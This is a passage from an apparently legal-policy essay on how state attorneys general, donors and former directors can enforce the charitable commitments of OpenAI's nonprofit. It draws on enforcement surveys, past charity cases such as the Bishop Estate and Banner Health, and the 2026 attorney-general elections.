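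Under an old common-law rule, deadlines for suing do not bind the king. Many American courts still apply this rule to a state that is protecting public rights, unless a statute sets a deadline for the state. But waiting can still hurt the state's case, because its silence can count as approval under *Kirby*.

The longer period makes sense because the public usually learns about a charity's decisions late. Donors have the same problem. The journal entry that helped Musk most came out only because he sued, so a donor who waits for evidence like that before suing may sue too late.

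### Would wider standing help?

Musk's case made public some information that the states' reviews had not, including Brockman's journal and Kolter's testimony about delayed models. Such disclosure is a benefit of letting other people sue, even when they lose.

OpenAI argued that the case was an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk had started xAI in 2023, and a group he led had tried to buy the nonprofit's assets in 2025. xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. A different judge dismissed that lawsuit in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers found it ironic that Musk was attacking OpenAI's for-profit structure while building a for-profit company in the same field.

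Sending the $150 billion to the charity would not have removed Musk's conflict of interest, because as a competitor he would still have gained from the breakup of OpenAI. A selfish motive does not make a claim false, however, and a competitor may be the only donor able to pay for a case this large.

A legislature could let donors sue but limit the role of those with a competing business. For example, such a donor could obtain documents and a ruling on whether the charity had broken its promises, while the attorney general proposed the remedy. The donor would then have less opportunity to use the case to harm a competitor. This arrangement would not help much if the attorney general had already approved the deal, so the judge would need the power to reject a weak remedy.

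Former directors are a safer group to allow to sue. They are few, they know what happened inside the charity, and most have nothing to gain from its collapse. The American Law Institute's rule for directors who lost their seats after raising a problem would probably do more for a charity like OpenAI than letting every donor sue. Former directors would still need money for lawyers. A state could let them recover their fees from the charity if they win, though that would leave the charity with less money.

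## How able and willing are attorneys general to act?

Because few others can sue, a charity's purpose depends heavily on whether one state office has the staff and the will to defend it. Most of these offices are tiny, though they can hire help for a big case. The officials who run them also have political reasons to take some cases and avoid others.

### The people who do the work

Lott, Boris and colleagues ran the first national survey of these offices for Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute, a research group, and reported it in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016). In 2013 and 2014 they reviewed the laws of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. They also surveyed 61 state offices that oversee charities, 92% of which replied, and interviewed officials at 39 of them.

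About 355 people oversaw charities for the states and territories, including accountants, investigators and support staff as well as lawyers. The country has about a million charities, so that is one person for every 2,800. The table shows how few staff most states and territories had.

| Full-time posts for charity oversight | States and territories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 15 | 31% |
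| 1 to 2.9 | 10 | 21% |
| 3 to 4.9 | 7 | 15% |
| 5 to 9.9 | 7 | 15% |
| 10 or more | 9 | 19% |

No newer national count seems to exist. The timeline of the Urban Institute's *Regulation of Nonprofits and Philanthropy Project* lists an updated guide to state laws in 2019, but no second staff survey.

The big states have more staff but far more charities. Brody cites a 2002 audit that found 10 charity lawyers in California for about 82,000 registered charities, and 18 in New York for about 40,000. That year New York's attorney general said his charities bureau had six accountants and still tracked charities on index cards.

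In the survey, 98% of offices wrote to charities about violations, 88% reached settlements, 80% used fines, 79% used injunctions, and 53% obtained court orders to dissolve charities. Lott and colleagues did not collect data on how often offices acted, so an office that sought one injunction in five years counts the same as one that sought 50.

When asked about their most common areas of enforcement, 62% of officials named fundraising abuses, 36% named governance, and 36% named enforcing trusts. Working mostly on fundraising abuses does not prepare a lawyer well to value a cap on an AI company's profits.

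If each of the 355 staff members cost $150,000 a year, the whole country would spend about $53 million a year on charity oversight. That is 0.04% of the $130 billion stake that the OpenAI Foundation received in 2025.

States can partly make up for this by hiring outsiders, as Delaware did when it reviewed OpenAI. OpenAI must pay for the experts on later major changes. But without an independent monitor like those in some hospital deals, permanent staff still have to prepare for the quarterly meetings, read the reports and notice when one is missing.

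It is unclear how much more a bigger office would do. Lott and colleagues found that small offices were about as likely as large ones to use most enforcement tools, although large offices more often pursued criminal cases and sought restitution for charities. But in a later brief based on the same survey, the Urban Institute found that offices with more staff did a wider range of enforcement and outreach work.

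Officials can also fail to act for reasons unrelated to money. Brody describes the Foundation for New Era Philanthropy, a Pennsylvania charity that promised to double other charities' money in six months. State officials learned of the scheme about 23 months before it collapsed in 1995. Legislative staff who investigated thought the founder's wealthy and respected friends had intimidated the regulators, and did not blame a lack of employees.

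### Do stronger rules change what nonprofits do?

In *Constraining Managers without Owners*, Desai and Yetman (2015) scored the strength of each state's rules for nonprofits and compared the scores with how nonprofits behaved. In states with stronger provisions for detecting and punishing misconduct by managers, nonprofits spent more on charitable work, foundations paid out more, and managers earned less.

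In an earlier version of the study, Desai and Yetman examined two kinds of rules separately. Stronger limits on distributing a nonprofit's money to private persons were associated with more charitable spending and higher foundation payouts, and stricter reporting requirements with lower pay for insiders. Nonprofits in states with stronger rules also spread their resources more evenly over time and did more during economic downturns.

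These results suggest that state oversight can protect a charity's money, but they are only correlations. States with strict rules may also have larger charities, richer donors or more reporters looking for scandals, and any of these could affect managers' pay. A score based on a state's rules also doesn't measure enforcement, since a state can have an excellent statute and only one half-time employee to enforce it.

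The study also provides little evidence about whether charities keep to their missions. If a charity sells its hospital and spends the proceeds on clinics, its charitable spending may rise even though it has abandoned its original purpose. Herpfer and colleagues' research on hospital conversions is more relevant to this question because it measured whether the hospital stayed nonprofit.

### What the Bishop Estate cost an attorney general

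Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, who died in 1884, left most of her land in trust to pay for schools for Hawaiian children. By the 1990s the trust, known as the Bishop Estate, was worth billions of dollars, and its five trustees each received up to about $1 million a year. The justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court chose the trustees. One trustee had led the state House and another the state Senate.

In August 1997 the Honolulu Star-Bulletin published "Broken Trust", an essay in which five prominent residents accused the trustees of mismanagement and the justices of choosing them for political reasons. Within days, Governor Ben Cayetano told his attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate. She later asked the courts to remove trustees.

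In April 1999 the state Senate voted 14–11 against confirming Bronster for a second term. Many people in Hawaii saw the vote as punishment for the investigation. The case continued, and in early May, just over a week after the vote, a judge temporarily removed four of the trustees and accepted the fifth's offer to step aside. By the end of the year all five had left permanently.

Bronster shares the credit with the Internal Revenue Service, which had threatened to revoke the trust's tax exemption if the trustees stayed. That threat gave the judge a strong reason to act quickly. A state attorney general who takes on powerful people in the state may need support from a federal agency.

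The case also suggests that appointing attorneys general would not take the politics out of the job. Brody counted 43 states that elected theirs as of 2004. In Hawaii the governor appoints the attorney general, so Bronster did not have to run for election, but she needed the votes of senators, some of whom had worked with the trustees she was investigating.

### Whose interests do officials defend?

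Brody's main criticism is that attorneys general tend to protect the people who elect them rather than the people a charity's founders chose to benefit, who may live mostly in other states. She also argues that elections encourage officials to avoid politically dangerous cases and to join popular ones that are really about a board's business judgment. Her leading example is Hershey, because Mike Fisher was running for governor when he stopped the sale.

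An older New York case shows that the problem can arise without an election. Sailors' Snug Harbor, a retirement home for seamen on Staten Island, wanted to move to North Carolina. New York's attorney general objected that the new site was remote and lacked the city's opportunities. In 1972 the court allowed the move. It noted that the residents were 77 years old on average, that three quarters were born abroad, and that less than 15% had lived in New York City before entering the home.

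Banner Health, an Arizona nonprofit that ran hospitals and nursing homes in eight states, began selling facilities in North and South Dakota. It planned to spend the proceeds elsewhere, including in Arizona and Colorado, where demand was growing faster. The attorneys general of both Dakotas objected, arguing that the money belonged to the communities that had supported the facilities with donations and tax exemptions. Banner faced a similar challenge in New Mexico.

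South Dakota's Supreme Court rejected part of this argument in 2003. It held that donations for something narrower than Banner's overall purpose did not by themselves create an implied charitable trust. But it left open a constructive trust, a remedy in which a court treats someone as holding property for others because keeping it would be unjust. To get one, the state would have to show that Banner had unfairly enriched itself at the communities' expense.

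In North Dakota a trial judge went further and dismissed the state's case, finding that the state had not shown that Banner's gain was unjustified. The judge did not, however, accept Banner's argument that it could not have enriched itself because it would still spend the money on charity. The state appealed, and in December 2003 Banner paid $1 million to settle. The attorney general said the money would go to health care in North Dakota.

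It is hard to know what to conclude from that payment. Banner had won in the trial court and paid anyway, which fits Brody's claim that charities often settle because they cannot afford a long fight with the state. But $1 million was probably a small amount to pay to end the case, and settling left Banner free to use the rest of the money in other states.

The states also had a reasonable point, since people who gave to their local nursing home probably did not expect their gifts to end up in Phoenix. But as in the *Hahnemann* case, such gifts may account for only a small part of what a hospital is worth.

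When a charity operates on both sides of a state line, the attorneys general of both states can claim the same money. Health Midwest, a nonprofit hospital system in the Kansas City area, agreed to sell its assets to HCA for $1.125 billion. When it asked a court which state had authority over it, the attorneys general of Missouri and Kansas both responded by suing to remove its board for abandoning its charitable purpose. Under settlements in 2003, each state got its own foundation, and the two foundations received a total of about $520 million after expenses. Neither attorney general stopped the sale, and Brody remarks that no politician really wanted to.

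### When the state keeps the money

In New York, the state government took most of the proceeds of a conversion. In 2002 the legislature allowed Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield, a large nonprofit health insurer, to become a for-profit company on condition that 95% of the proceeds go to the state and 5% to a new charitable foundation. Empire's first share offering that November valued it at about $2 billion, which would make the state's part worth about $1.9 billion and the foundation's about $100 million.

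New York planned to spend its part on health care, including raises for health care workers. Their union endorsed Governor George Pataki for re-election that year. California, by contrast, had required its Blue Cross plan to put its value into two independent foundations.

The attorney general's office would normally protect a nonprofit's assets from being diverted, but it also defends the state's laws in court. Consumers Union, then the publisher of Consumer Reports, and other groups challenged the law instead, and the proceeds went into escrow while the case continued. In 2005 New York's highest court dismissed the challenge in *Consumers Union v. State*, which allowed the state to spend the money.

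Brody considers it illegitimate for a legislature to decide where a charity's assets go. English kings could redirect charitable property by royal prerogative, but in the United States that power passed to the courts, which can use it only under the cy pres doctrine. A legislature that can keep the proceeds also has a strong reason to approve a sale, regardless of the effect on the charity's original mission.

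Still, the case is a weaker precedent for charities than it looks. Brody classes Blue Cross plans like Empire as mutual-benefit nonprofits, which serve their subscribers, rather than as charities. A legislature that tried to take the OpenAI Foundation's shares would have a much harder time overcoming the constitutional protection of private property.

### The case for elected officials

The reply to Brody is that somebody has to represent the public, and an elected official at least answers to voters, while the directors of most charities answer to nobody and often choose their own successors. The charity may also have grown rich partly through tax exemptions that taxpayers paid for. When a hospital closes or moves its money away, the people who live nearby bear much of the loss, so it is reasonable for their attorney general to ask why.

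Local loyalty can also match what a donor wanted. In 1975 Beryl Buck left oil stock worth about $10 million to help the needy of Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the country. Ten years later the stock was worth $400 million, and the San Francisco Foundation asked a court to let it spend some of the income elsewhere in the Bay Area. The attorney general opposed the request and won the case. Many people thought the money would have done more good in Oakland, but the attorney general was defending the purpose Buck had written down.

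Brody accepts that donors often think locally. Her objection is strongest when a charity serves people far away, because no state official has a political reason to look after them. Children from other states who might have attended the Hershey school could not vote against Fisher. Most of the people OpenAI's charity is supposed to benefit will never vote in Delaware or California.

Those two states may still protect the charity's mission. Their voters also want AI to be safe, so on safety their interests largely match everyone else's. Those interests could diverge over where OpenAI keeps its headquarters, or over whether the Foundation spends its grants in California or in poorer countries. On those questions, an elected official will probably favor their own state.

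Brody's cases cannot show how common this bias is. She chose well-publicized disputes, and she warns that officials settle most matters out of public view. Nobody has published a comparison of how often attorneys general side with a charity's purpose when it conflicts with a local interest.

### What the 2026 elections changed

Commitments such as OpenAI's may have to last for decades, while attorneys general serve four-year terms. A new attorney general can drop a predecessor's lawsuit, stop attending meetings or agree to weaker terms. Turnover can also help, as when a newly elected attorney general in New York backed Adele Smithers. North Carolina's lawsuit against HCA continued after the state's attorney general changed.

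The attorneys general of California and Delaware both won re-election in November 2026. In California, Rob Bonta defeated the Republican Michael Gates, with 63.6% of the vote in an early count reported in Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026). In Delaware, Kathy Jennings easily won the Democratic primary in September and was seeking a third four-year term, according to WHYY's *Delaware election 2026* (2026). Democrats then won every statewide office, as they have in each election since 2016, according to Baker's *Democrats sweep statewide elected seats; Republicans search for answers* (2026).

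The two officials who negotiated the OpenAI agreements will normally hold office from January 2027 until January 2031. They know the terms, and their reputations are tied to them. That could make them quick to enforce a promise, but it could also make them reluctant to admit that they accepted too little in 2025.

Bonta has been more openly critical than Jennings since the Hugging Face attack. He has sued OpenAI, while Jennings's office has served a subpoena. Neither seems to have announced plans to reopen the restructuring.

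The timing of these moves only weakly supports the idea that politics drove them. News of Delaware's subpoena came out the day before the election, but Jennings was running in a state where her party rarely loses. Bonta sued 13 days after he won, too late to gain votes that year. But an official may still be thinking about a later campaign for another office.

California limits its attorneys general to two terms, so Bonta cannot run for the office again in 2030. If OpenAI's promises need to last 24 years and each attorney general serves for eight, three people in turn would have to enforce them in each state. If each has an 80% chance of taking the job seriously, the chance that all three in one state do is only 51%.

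Having two states makes it more likely that at least one pays attention throughout. If their choices were independent, the chance would be 88%. In practice it would be lower, because the two offices often act together and face pressure from the same company.
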